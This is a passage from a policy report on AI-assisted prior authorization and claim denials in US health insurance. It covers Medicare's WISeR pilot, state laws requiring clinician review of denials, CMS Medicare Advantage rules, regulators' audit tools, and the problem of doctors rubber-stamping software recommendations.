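CMS says WISeR targets care that wastes money and can harm patients. When the agency announced the program, Sutton said these low-value services "offer patients minimal benefit" and can cause physical harm and psychological stress, according to Stateline's *Medicare's new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*. Federal inspectors had found unusual billing patterns and several cases of fraud involving skin substitutes. In its official notice, CMS (2025) also cited Medicare Advantage plans that reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear criteria.

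The agency adds that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, that licensed clinicians make the final decision on every refusal, and that it audits the companies. The rules limit what a company can properly refuse, but the pilot lets a company with a financial interest in the outcome decide whether a particular record meets them. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before the program took effect. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

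Wyden then proposed a resolution to repeal the program, but the Senate voted 50 to 46 on July 16 against taking it up. The vote followed party lines, according to Olsen (2026) in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Opposition in the House had been less partisan. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have barred federal spending on WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running.

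The pilot could face another vote soon, because the stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. A June 2025 planning document released to EFF lists air ambulance transport, cancer treatment, MRI scans and drugs without public coverage criteria as possible additions to the pilot. A three-day delay is tolerable for some back injections but could be dangerous for a patient who needs an air ambulance.

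### What remains unknown about the AI

Each company runs its own proprietary algorithm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*, so patients with the same records could get different answers in different states. EFF says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies used to train them. Its lawsuit also seeks any tests for accuracy, bias and hallucinations (false statements that an AI model presents as fact).

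In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair (2026) argues that "AI-assisted" best describes WISeR because people take part in the review. But the term could cover a program that only checks whether a form is complete or one that reads the whole medical record and drafts a refusal for the clinician to sign. Without knowing which of these each company uses, or how long its clinicians spend on a case, outsiders can't tell whether the required review guards against automation bias or mainly adds a signature.

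Many of the documented failures did not involve a model's judgment. In Arizona, for example, doctors received approval from Zyter but were then denied payment because Medicare's system had not yet issued a tracking number.

In a June letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026), Democratic lawmakers wrote that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot and asked for answers by July 15. Even full approval and appeal figures from every state would not isolate the software's effect, because each company also has different clinicians reviewing requests from different doctors and patients. CMS could learn much more by sending the same sample of past requests to all six companies and recording what the software recommended and what the clinician decided. Independent doctors would judge the same files without seeing either.

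## State laws on who may deny care

CMS requires a clinician to review every WISeR refusal but sets no minimum for that review. State laws impose similar requirements on private insurers, and some also list what the reviewer has to consider. KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in prior authorization or claims review by April 28, 2026, and at least 25 had issued guidance based on the insurance commissioners' model bulletin. Later lists add Colorado, Georgia and Iowa. All nine earlier laws are meant to keep a person responsible for denials, but they differ on whether a quick signature is enough.

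### California's SB 1120

Before SB 1120, California already allowed only licensed physicians and other health professionals competent in the clinical issues to deny care as not medically necessary, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The patients suing Cigna over PxDx rely on that rule. SB 1120, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, kept the rule and added duties for insurers that use software. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has a copy of the text, *California SB 1120* (2024).

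Under the new rule, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a clinician can make that decision, "by reviewing and considering" the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The older rule specified who decides but not what that person must review. The new rule sets no minimum review time and doesn't specify whether the clinician must open the medical record or can read an AI-written summary instead. If the summary omits a treatment that already failed, the clinician may believe they have considered the patient's history when they have missed part of it.

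SB 1120 also requires the software to base its output on the patient's history, circumstances and records, as applicable, and not "solely on a group dataset". The word "solely" makes this requirement easy for a statistical model to meet. nH Predict compares patients with 6 million others, but it starts from each patient's own age, diagnosis and abilities, so the maker of a similar model could argue that it complies. PxDx would have more trouble because it compares only codes. Cigna's argument that PxDx isn't an algorithm would not help, because SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" and applies to review before, during and after care.

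State regulators can inspect the software and must check compliance with these rules during their regular on-site surveys of health plans. Insurers must "periodically" review the software's performance and outcomes and revise it to maximize accuracy, but the law sets no interval for these reviews and no acceptable error rate. Insurers must also describe their use of software in written policies, which anyone can request, but the law doesn't require them to disclose it in the denial letter. When an insurer refuses a doctor's request, it must give the doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible for the decision.

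The director of the state's managed care department can impose a penalty for each failure to comply, after notice and a chance for a hearing. This section of the law sets no dollar amount. A parallel part covers insurers under the state insurance commissioner.

Another clause requires that the software not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". Read literally, this would make the insurer responsible for every harmful denial the software contributed to, even if a human reviewed it carefully. Regulators would probably find the narrower duties easier to enforce.

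### How the other statutes differ

The table compares the rules for denying care on grounds of medical necessity. The Maryland entry follows the House text of the bill.

| State | What a denial requires | Software covered | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A clinician considers the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | AI, algorithms and other software | Before, during and after care |
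| Washington | A clinician considers the same three things, and AI is not the "sole means" | Mainly machine learning | Prior authorization |
| Arizona | The medical director reviews each denial individually, with independent medical judgment, and does not rely solely on another source's recommendation | Any source of recommendations | Prior authorization and claims |
| Utah | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment and does not rely solely on another source's recommendation | Any source of recommendations | Prior authorization |
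| Texas | No automated system makes the decision, "wholly or partly" | Algorithms that use data analytics | Before and after care |
| Illinois | A clinical peer makes the decision | Automated algorithms | Before, during and after care |
| Maryland | Software does not deny care or replace the clinician's role | AI, algorithms and other software | Utilization review |
| Nebraska | A physician or clinical peer decides, and AI is not the "sole basis" | AI-based algorithms | Mainly prior authorization |
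| Alabama | A clinician competent to evaluate the AI's conclusion decides | AI that learns from experience | Prior authorization |

Arizona's law is among the shortest and strictest. Medical directors already had to sign written denials, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives, and the law adds a duty of individual review, which a signature alone did not guarantee. An earlier version of the bill, described in another summary by the Arizona House of Representatives (2025), banned AI denials and covered disputes over experimental treatment. The final text, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), never mentions AI. The law took effect after June 30, 2026, and applies whether the recommendation comes from software, a nurse or an outside contractor.

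The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) uses nearly the same words but leaves out "individually". The reviewer must know the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. From January 1, 2027, insurers must also tell regulators, doctors and patients if they use AI to review requests.

Texas legislators changed the central rule of *S.B. No. 815* (2025) twice. The bill as introduced barred AI only as the "sole basis" of a denial. A Senate committee's version would have barred insurers from using automated systems even to suggest a denial or help make one, and would have required a doctor in the same or a similar specialty to decide whenever a physician had ordered the care. The final law drops those provisions. It forbids using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly," a denial, but allows "administrative support". The insurance commissioner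 can inspect an insurer's use of such systems at any time.

Illinois requires a "clinical peer", someone in the same profession and the same or a similar specialty as the clinicians who usually manage the patient's condition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2472* summarizes the rule, and the full text is in AGORA's *Idaho HB 2472 (Managed Care Reform and Patient Rights Act), Sec. 30* (2024), whose title names the wrong state. Board-certified physicians must also write the criteria that an algorithm uses and verify that its results match them, before new criteria take effect and after someone finds an error. This check is useful for a system like PxDx, where a mistake in one list can affect thousands of patients, but it would not show whether a large language model had overlooked a line in one patient's chart.

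Maryland's *House Bill 820* (2025) resembles California's law but requires insurers to review their software at least quarterly. California's law lists all the kinds of facts about a patient that software must use, while Maryland's joins them with "or", so an insurer could argue that one kind is enough. The bill became law as Chapter 747 and took effect in October 2025 (Maryland General Assembly, 2025).

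The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) is the only one of these laws that directly regulates pay. It bars companies that review requests from earning money based on how many they deny, and from rewarding or penalizing reviewers for the number of denials they issue or uphold. The WISeR formula would be hard to reconcile with that rule if state law applied to traditional Medicare. The rule might not cover naviHealth's target, because the company counted days of care rather than denials.

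The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) copies California's list of what the clinician must consider. Its definition of AI covers machine learning, although a separate sentence forbids using any algorithm to deny care without human review. The state's insurance commissioner can audit an insurer's policies and procedures for AI, a narrower power than California's authority to inspect the software itself.

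Alabama's law, in force since October 1, 2026, restricts insurers the least. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63*, as introduced, covered any algorithm or software tool. The enacted *SB63* (2026) covers only AI "capable of improving performance based upon learned experience" without significant human oversight. This definition excludes a fixed list like the one in PxDx, and an insurer might argue that it also excludes a language model that stops learning after training. The insurer can also satisfy the law's main requirements with a signed statement based on "reasonable reliance" on its own policies and its vendors.

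Some newer laws use weaker wording. Georgia's SB 444, effective January 1, 2027, requires a review in which a clinical peer "participates" and bars AI from superseding the peer's judgment, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Iowa's law, which took effect in July 2026, lets AI do the initial review but not serve as the sole basis for a denial. Colorado's HB 1139 also covers pharmacy benefit managers and independent review companies, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Counts of these laws differ partly because it is unclear which laws qualify. Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials* (2025), for example, includes Connecticut.

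### Fifty denials in five minutes

Suppose an AI system drafts 50 denials of prior authorization for lack of medical necessity, each with a 300-word explanation. A doctor who has not worked on these files before and looks only at the drafts signs all of them in five minutes, or six seconds each. Just reading the drafts at 250 words a minute would take an hour.

This is plainly unlawful in California and Washington, because nobody can review and consider a doctor's recommendation and a patient's circumstances in six seconds. Even if the draft contained all of that information, the reviewing doctor did not have time to read it. It is also unlawful in Arizona, because the doctor did not review the denials individually or use independent judgment, and relied solely on a recommendation from another source. It will be unlawful in Utah too once that state's law takes effect.

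In Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Alabama, the insurer has an arguable defense. Illinois requires a clinical peer to make the denial but doesn't specify how the peer must decide. If the 50 patients needed care from several specialties, one doctor probably could not be a peer for all of them, and some denials would be unlawful for that reason alone. If all 50 denials were for knee surgery and the doctor was an orthopedic surgeon, the insurer could argue that a peer made each decision. In Maryland, it could argue that the doctor decided to deny care and the software only drafted the denials.

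Nebraska's "sole basis" test has a similar gap. The insurer would say the doctor's agreement was a second basis for the decision. A regulator could answer that a doctor who considered only the AI's draft added no second basis. In Alabama, the clinician must be competent to evaluate the AI's conclusion, but a competent clinician could still approve it without evaluating it. Alabama can still act if an insurer denies care without considering the patient's history, although the insurer may cite its signed statement of compliance.

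Judge Drozd took the view that pushing a button did not keep Cigna's promise that a medical director would make the decision, which supports the regulator's side of these arguments. A court could read "makes" in the Illinois statute the same way. But Drozd was interpreting plan documents on a motion to dismiss, and courts in other states don't have to follow him.

The text of the Texas law alone doesn't settle whether the 50 denials are lawful. If drafting a denial counts as partly making it, all 50 are unlawful, and would be even if the doctor had spent an hour on each. If the draft is only a suggestion and the doctor makes the decision, the law may allow them. Legislators removed a ban on suggesting or assisting with a denial from the bill, which favors the second interpretation. But the final law's definition of an automated decision system includes systems that suggest or recommend decisions,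 and the word "partly" should have some effect.

### What a regulator would need to prove it

Now suppose that the regulator knows only when the doctor signed. The doctor may have spent the whole day reading the files and then approved the letters together at five o'clock. From the signatures alone, it is impossible to tell whether the insurer broke the law in any of these states, except perhaps in Texas under the stricter reading. The regulator would need:

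- logs of which documents the doctor opened for each patient, and when
- the AI's drafts, the final letters, and any cases in which the doctor rejected a recommended denial
- the doctor's specialty and workload, and any targets for speed or denials
- complete medical records for a sample of the cases, so that independent doctors could decide them without seeing the AI's recommendation

The logs are better evidence of a violation than of compliance. If the doctor never opened a patient's record and nobody supplied its contents in another form, the doctor did not really review the patient's history. But a record could stay open for four minutes without the doctor reading it. The independent decisions would show whether the denials were right, but not whether the doctor reviewed them lawfully.

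None of the provisions compared here requires an insurer to log what the reviewer opened and for how long. An insurer could therefore give inspectors its software, policies and signed letters and still have nothing that shows how the doctor reached the decision. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a guide for health plans, asks whether plans could show regulators "how a human reviewer shaped each adverse determination an algorithm touched".

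Reporting rules can help regulators decide where to look. Washington requires insurers to report each year the percentage of prior authorization denials that AI aided. Since June 2026, a second Maryland law has required quarterly reports on the number of denials, the type of service and whether software played a part, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Maryland's commissioner can also investigate a significant increase in denials. A ninefold rise in one category, like UnitedHealthcare's for skilled nursing, should stand out in such data. But regulators can learn little about rubber-stamping from the share of denials that AI aided, because a denial counts as AI-aided however carefully the doctor reviewed it.

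The consequences vary as much as the duties. California could penalize the insurer for each of the 50 failures. Illinois starts with a corrective action plan and can order the company to stop if it still doesn't comply. Alabama can fine an insurer up to $5,000, but only for repeat violations that suggest a general business practice. If the state treated the 50 denials as one such violation, the fine would be at most $100 per denial. Alabama can also suspend or revoke the insurer's license, a much stronger threat but hard to use against a company that covers a large part of the state.

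Several of these laws are too new to have produced much enforcement. In California, patients can try to enforce the rule themselves, as the Cigna plaintiffs are doing under the Unfair Competition Law. Other states' consumer protection laws sometimes let individuals sue, but KFF describes using them against automated denials only as a possibility.

### Denials and patients that state law does not reach

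These laws mostly don't cover administrative denials, such as those for a wrong code or an excluded service. The laws in Washington, Utah and Alabama cover only prior authorization, so they would not apply to a system like PxDx, which handles bills after care.

Indiana's HB 1271, in force since July 2026, fills part of this gap by regulating downcoding, in which an insurer changes the billing code to one that pays less. Silverboard and colleagues explain that an insurer can't use AI as the sole basis for downcoding a claim unless a health professional reviews the patient's medical record. The law also bars doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit claims without a human check.

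The larger gap comes from ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. ERISA has an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, which kept it from overriding the California claim against Cigna. The exception generally does not help members of self-insured plans, because ERISA does not let states treat those plans as insurers. KFF concludes that ERISA would probably override state AI rules on claims review for these plans, which cover about two-thirds of workers with employer coverage.

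Illinois tries to reach part of this group through the companies that conduct utilization review for self-insured plans. Its registration rules apply to those companies but exempt the plans themselves. A company could object that this indirectly regulates the plans, and the outcome would depend on how a court reads ERISA.

Federal law also gives members of self-insured plans some protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor hasn't explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. Employers also have a duty to monitor the companies they hire. According to KFF, employees have so far lost lawsuits accusing employers of breaching such duties in running health plans. The department's case against UMR shows that federal enforcement is possible, but it required a lawsuit and concerned denials going back to 2015.

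These laws also don't cover Medicare. Arizona, Texas and Washington have rules on who may deny care and are part of the WISeR pilot, but their residents in traditional Medicare depend on the federal rules for that program.

### Conflicting rules, delay and cost

A national insurer can't easily use the same process in every state. Georgia's law expressly allows AI to take part in decisions, while the Texas law may forbid it to make even part of a denial. Illinois requires the right kind of specialist, and the definition of AI varies by state. The insurer could follow the strictest rule everywhere, but this is harder when that rule's meaning is unclear. According to Silverboard and colleagues, the 2026 laws share the principle that AI can assist but insurers can't rely on it alone to deny care. A company that gave every medical necessity denial a documented individual review would satisfy much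 of what the nine states require.

Insurers promote AI as a way to give patients faster answers, and waiting for a doctor's review could slow those answers down. But most of these laws let software approve requests immediately, so the extra wait falls mainly on patients whom the insurer might refuse. Legislators can also make delay count against the insurer. In Nebraska, a request counts as approved if the insurer misses the deadline, which is 72 hours for urgent care and seven days for other care once the insurer has the necessary information.

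Under a strict law, a doctor who spent ten minutes on each of the 50 files would need more than eight hours instead of five minutes. For cheap services like the nerve test that Cigna added to PxDx, an individual review can cost more than it saves, so the insurer would do better to pay such claims without reviewing them. Patients would face fewer surprise bills, but the insurer would also pay for some unnecessary tests, and members would eventually share that cost through their premiums.

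Insurers that keep their 2025 pledge to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization have already accepted much of the expense, which partly answers the objection. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska welcomed its state's law and worked with hospital and doctors' associations to find a consensus. The law's wording makes that support easier to understand, since a "sole basis" rule costs an insurer much less than a duty to read every file.

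### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration argues that varying state rules make the United States less competitive, and it wants a national standard. In 2025, congressional Republicans tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The administration's AI Action Plan that July recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with "burdensome" rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order does not repeal any state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court to block them.

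The administration's 2026 framework recommends that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws but preserve general state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. KFF notes that it is unclear whether rules about insurance claims would be overridden or preserved. The framework would also keep states from penalizing AI developers for what others do with their models, but this would matter little here because state laws on who may deny care mostly regulate the insurer. The framework would not override any state law unless Congress passed a law based on it.

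Despite the order, Alabama, Georgia, Indiana, Utah and Washington have since enacted laws on insurers' use of AI. Washington's passed with no votes against it. Texas had approved its law by 30 to 0 in the Senate and 116 to 13 in the House.

If Congress overrides state AI laws, the effect may depend on how each state worded its statute. A ban on AI as the "sole basis" of a denial is explicitly an AI law. Arizona's requirement of an individual review would be harder to challenge because it applies to recommendations from any source. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) promotes the law as protection against AI, and an opponent could cite it as evidence of the law's purpose. But a court that struck down the law would also remove a patient's protection against a medical director who signs whatever a nurse recommends.

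## Medicare rules and insurance commissioners' examinations

Since January 2024, federal rules from CMS have let Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms but required them to decide each case on the patient's own circumstances. State insurance commissioners have issued guidance on AI for the policies that states regulate, and are developing a common way to examine it. Both CMS and the commissioners can inspect an insurer's paperwork, but finding out whether its denials were right is much harder.

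### Medicare's rule on individual decisions

CMS issued its rule in April 2023, and the current text is in eCFR's *Subpart C—Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*. An insurer must base medical necessity decisions on Medicare's coverage criteria, on whether the care is reasonable and necessary, and on the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. It can add its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence.

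That part of the regulation doesn't mention algorithms. In February 2024, CMS sent insurers a memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, that explains how the rule applies to software. An insurer can use an algorithm to help it decide but remains responsible for following the rule. The memo covers simple if-then rules as well as predictive models and AI, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its software is too basic to count as AI.

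An algorithm breaks the Medicare rule if it determines coverage from "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history", or instead of the doctor's recommendation or the clinical notes. Many states have since copied this guidance into their own laws, according to Silverboard and colleagues. The guidance has much the same weakness as California's ban on relying "solely" on group data, since a model like nH Predict arguably uses both group data and the patient's own.

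The limits on criteria could be more important for software that learns. CMS wrote that AI must not shift an insurer's criteria over time and that software must not apply criteria the insurer hasn't made public. Suppose a model trained on past decisions starts recommending denials for patients who live with a relative, because reviewers often assumed that the relative would provide care. The insurer would then be applying an unpublished criterion that no employee ever wrote down. The insurer might not know this, and neither would a patient whose denial letter cited only the official criteria. To find out, someone would have to compare the model's recommendations for patients who differ only in their living situation.

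The rule also requires a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's criteria, to review a medical necessity denial before the insurer issues it. CMS had heard that some insurers refused to pay for hospital care after the fact and called this a "payment" review, not a decision about medical necessity. It rejected that description and said the same requirement applies to these denials. An insurer that approved the care in advance can't later refuse to pay for lack of medical necessity, unless it has good cause or there is reliable evidence of fraud.

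Neither the rule nor the memo specifies what the professional must read or how long the review should take so, as in some states, an insurer could argue that a doctor's brief look at an AI-written draft is enough.

### Applying the guidance to a forecast of nursing-home days

In an example involving a forecast like nH Predict's, CMS said that software can predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but the insurer can't end coverage on that prediction alone. Coverage can end only when the patient no longer needs that level of care, and the insurer must reassess the patient to establish this before it sends a termination notice.

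The table applies the guidance to a woman with a broken hip whose forecast is 17 days.

| What the insurer does | Does the guidance allow it? |
|---|---|
| Uses the forecast to schedule a review for day 15 | Yes |
| Reassesses her on day 15, finds that she will no longer need nursing-home care after day 17, and ends coverage then | Yes, if she no longer needs it on day 17 |
| Ends coverage on day 17 because the forecast has run out | No |
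| Reassesses her, finds that she still needs the care, and ends coverage anyway | No |
| Refuses to admit her and offers therapy at home, although her doctor ordered a nursing home and she meets the criteria | No, though she may choose the therapy |

The guidance is harder to apply when a doctor who knows the forecast glances at a patient's record and agrees that she can leave. The insurer could say that it did not rely on the forecast "alone", but this defense would not be enough if she still needed the care, because the guidance also sets a condition about the patient's health. It doesn't specify who must reassess her, or whether reading the nursing home's notes is enough. It also doesn't address staff targets, so an insurer could have a reassessment on file for every patient while pressing its employees to match the forecasts.

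In a fast-track appeal, the insurer has to prove that ending coverage was correct and give a specific, detailed explanation. This strongly protects patients, but only if they appeal.

Auditors could learn more from many stays than from one. If the days patients need vary around their forecasts with a standard deviation of 8 days, as assumed earlier for nH Predict, only about 5% of stays should end on exactly the forecast date. If 40% did, the forecast would almost certainly be influencing the decisions. Some clustering could come from scheduling reviews around the forecast, which the guidance allows, so auditors would still need to read the files.

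### The safeguards that CMS proposed and dropped

In November 2024, under President Biden, CMS proposed further rules on AI. Its *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2024) would require insurers to provide services equitably, whether a person or an automated system is involved. Insurers using AI would also have to avoid discriminating on any factor related to a patient's health. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, CMS also reminded insurers that they are responsible for AI that they license or that their contractors use, and suggested regularly reviewing these systems for discrimination.

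The Trump administration issued the final rule in April 2025 without the AI provisions (CMS, *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program*, 2025). CMS said it would keep considering whether it needed rules on AI, according to Patil and Graham in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*. The final rule also left out a clearer definition of insurers' internal coverage criteria and a requirement to break down by service the annual analysis of whether insurers denied care more often to certain groups. A year later, CMS abolished that analysis and the requirement that each insurer's utilization management committee include a health equity expert (CMS, *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule*, 2026).

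The AI proposal that CMS dropped addressed unequal treatment and would not have required doctors to spend longer reviewing denials. Dropping it did not make it legal to deny care by algorithm, because the 2023 requirement to decide on individual circumstances is still in force. Losing the breakdown of denials by service may matter more, since it could have shown a jump in nursing-home denials that a total would not reveal. The 2025 rule did include one useful protection by making clear that patients can appeal decisions an insurer makes during their care.

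### What the audits and penalties show

CMS planned to check compliance in 2024 by auditing insurers that served about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. CMS said physicians would review denied requests to see whether the insurers had followed the coverage rules. Auditors would also check whether people with the right expertise had issued the denials.

CMS carried out 39 audits in 2024, 20 of them focused on the new utilization management rules, according to Gallagher's *CMS Releases Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* (2025). The audits covered almost 69% of people in Medicare Advantage and Medicare drug plans, a broader group than the one in CMS's 88% estimate. Healthcare Dive reports that CMS found insurers improperly delaying or denying requests for medication but gave no figures on how often improper actions occurred. LeadingAge, the nursing homes' association, took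 the findings as evidence that failures in insurers' internal processes were still delaying care.

The fines that followed mostly concerned other matters. The consultancy Ankura found that the themes behind the fines from the 2024 audits all related to drug coverage. Becker's *CMS Medicare fines keep coming* reports more than two dozen fines since January 2025, largely for errors that caused members to overpay.

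In July 2026, CMS published its next audit report, covering 2025, which it said "was not a typical audit year". According to AHA, the report describes recurring problems with prior authorization, appeals and contractor oversight, but most of the roughly $1.54 million in penalties resulted from cost-sharing and payment failures. A summary, CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, attributes many of the failures to operational breakdowns rather than misunderstandings of policy.

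These fines don't prove that insurers have stopped relying on forecasts. Insurers may have stopped, auditors may have missed violations, or CMS may have handled violations through warning letters and corrective action plans. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many denials the physicians reviewed and how many they judged wrong.

CMS will also collect insurers' internal coverage criteria every year, but only for services that require prior authorization. AHA's *CMS finalizes Medicare Part C Utilization Management Annual Data Submission requirements* reports that the agency excluded criteria used only for other reviews, such as reviews during care. CMS would therefore not receive a criterion that an insurer used only to end nursing-home stays through this collection. The agency also declined to finalize an audit procedure for the criteria, citing concerns about duplicate audits,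 though it may include the criteria in future audits.

### The prior authorization figures that insurers now publish

A January 2024 regulation required insurers to start publishing prior authorization figures on their websites by March 2026. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions* identifies the regulation as the Interoperability and Prior Authorization Final Rule. Patil and Graham explain that Medicare Advantage insurers must list the services that need authorization and report the percentages of requests they approved, denied, and approved after an appeal.

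Hughes compared denial rates for 2025, which ranged from 2% to 25%. A gap that wide is worth investigating, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean an insurer is stricter. One company may require authorization only for a few services that doctors often order unnecessarily and deny a quarter of the requests. Another may require it for almost everything and deny 2%, while refusing more care in total.

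The figures also combine very different decisions. Insurers report them for each Medicare contract, which can include dozens of plans, and don't separate them by service. If an insurer gets 100,000 requests, 2,000 of them for nursing homes, and its denial rate for nursing homes rises from 5% to 25%, it will deny 400 more requests, but its published rate will rise by only 0.4 percentage points. UnitedHealthcare's overall rate hid the rise in its post-acute denials in the same way.

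Separate figures for each plan and service would solve that problem but still wouldn't show what role software played in the denials. For example, two insurers could each deny 600 of 10,000 requests for nursing-home care. At the first, doctors read every record before they decide. At the second, software recommends the 600 denials and a doctor signs them all in an hour. Both publish a denial rate of 6%, and the percentage approved after appeal can't show which insurer reviews its cases better. The regulation also requires insurers to publish the average and median time from request to decision, but that time can include days in a queue, so it doesn't show how long a doctor spent on a request.

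Washington's and Maryland's reporting rules for private insurers would at least show that the second company uses AI in denials. For Medicare Advantage, the bipartisan Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act would require figures for each plan and service, along with information about the use of AI. The House unanimously passed an earlier version in 2022, when the Congressional Budget Office estimated its cost at about $16 billion over ten years. Patil and Graham expect a much lower estimate for the current bill because CMS has already adopted some of its provisions. In 2024, a separate group of lawmakers asked CMS to ban AI from coverage denials until the agency had systematically reviewed how insurers use it.

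### Medicaid's "individual" and the insurers' pledge

In Medicaid managed care, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny a service. The word "individual" seems to bar software from issuing a denial by itself. But a company could argue that a person who signs a draft denial without reading the file has made the decision. It could make the same argument under Illinois's requirement that a clinical peer make the decision.

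By May 2026 the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which advises Congress, had issued draft recommendations on automation in prior authorization, according to KFF. The commission can't bind the Medicaid companies, so any change would have to come from Congress, CMS or the states, whose contracts with the companies need CMS's approval. Preventing rubber-stamping would be harder than confirming that the "individual" must be human, because lawmakers or regulators would also need to specify what that person has to consider, as California did for private insurers.

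In 2025, many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization. The pledge is voluntary, and the published figures can't show whether insurers have kept it, because they don't include who reviewed a request or how.

Even full compliance with the pledge might change little, since UnitedHealth and Humana already say that doctors make every such denial. The pledge also doesn't cover bills for care already given, which are the bills Cigna reviews with PxDx.

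### The commissioners' model bulletin and evaluation tool

As an association of state regulators, the NAIC can't make law. In 2023 it adopted a model bulletin that each state can issue to its insurers, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin applies to every kind of insurance that states regulate, including car and home insurance, which the state laws on medical necessity don't cover. It applies to pricing and fraud detection as well as claims.

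The bulletin's main expectation, according to KFF, is that insurers comply with existing law. The usual rules against unfair trade practices and illegal discrimination still apply when an insurer uses AI to make or support a decision that affects a customer. The bulletin also instructs insurers to adopt written policies on how they use AI, with controls to reduce the risk of harm. Regulators can ask how an insurer or its vendor developed a system, how the insurer uses it, and what the outcomes have been. They can also request test and audit results.

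A commissioner could use these powers to ask State Farm which software screens its claims and how often it flags similar claims from different neighborhoods. The plaintiffs in *Huskey* have spent years in court trying to get such information. But the bulletin concerns AI systems and predictive models, so an insurer might argue that it doesn't cover a fixed list of codes. The bulletin also doesn't give commissioners authority over Medicare Advantage coverage decisions or self-insured employers' plans.

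To help examiners use these powers consistently, the NAIC has been developing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool. The 2025 draft is a four-part set of questionnaires. The insurer counts its AI systems and reports which ones affect consumers or its finances, describes how it governs them, gives details of the high-risk ones, and lists the data they use. An examiner can use the first answers to decide where to ask for more detail. The NAIC planned to pilot the tool with a group of states in 2026.

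A common questionnaire should make it harder for an insurer to be unsure what software it has, as State Farm appeared to be in *Huskey*. But the insurer supplies the answers, and if it doesn't classify its claims software as high-risk, the examiner may not think to ask for details.

### Checking a policy and checking a decision

Most health insurers in the NAIC's survey already had governance principles like the regulators' own. Such an insurer might have an AI committee that meets monthly, test each model for bias and require a doctor to sign every denial. An examiner who asked for the records would find them in order. But if the software missed infections recorded in nurses' notes and the doctors signed whatever it recommended, patients would still lose care they were entitled to, and the committee's minutes might not show it.

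Governance checks are still worth doing. They can reveal that an insurer never tested a model, or doesn't know how its vendor's software works, before many patients are harmed. They also require few resources, which matters to a state insurance department with few doctors and many companies to supervise.

Independent clinicians could check the insurer's decisions by reviewing a random sample of cases, but a small sample can be falsely reassuring. If the clinicians review 30 denials and find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they review 300 and find no errors, the upper limit falls to about 1%. For an insurer that issues 75,000 denials a year, a 1% limit still allows up to 750 wrongful denials.

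CMS's 2024 audits sampled final decisions, while the commissioners' examination of Allstate skipped its planned review of individual claim files. But a sample of final decisions can't show what the reviewing doctors contributed. If 98% of the denials were correct, the doctors might have caught the software's mistakes, or the software might have made few mistakes while the doctors signed everything. Only the catch rate, the share of the software's wrong recommendations that the doctors corrected, could distinguish the two.

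## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

An insurer can easily count how often its doctors change the software's recommendations, but it can't tell how many errors they miss without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Researchers solve this by giving doctors cases with known answers and including wrong advice in some of them. In several such experiments, doctors often accepted the wrong advice. Some of those who did had long experience, and some had already written down the right answer. The doctors judged diagnoses, treatments and medical images, not insurance claims, so the results apply to insurers' reviewers only indirectly.

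### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong recommendations, which is the catch rate, and mistakenly changes a share *f* of the right ones. Then:

override rate = *e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

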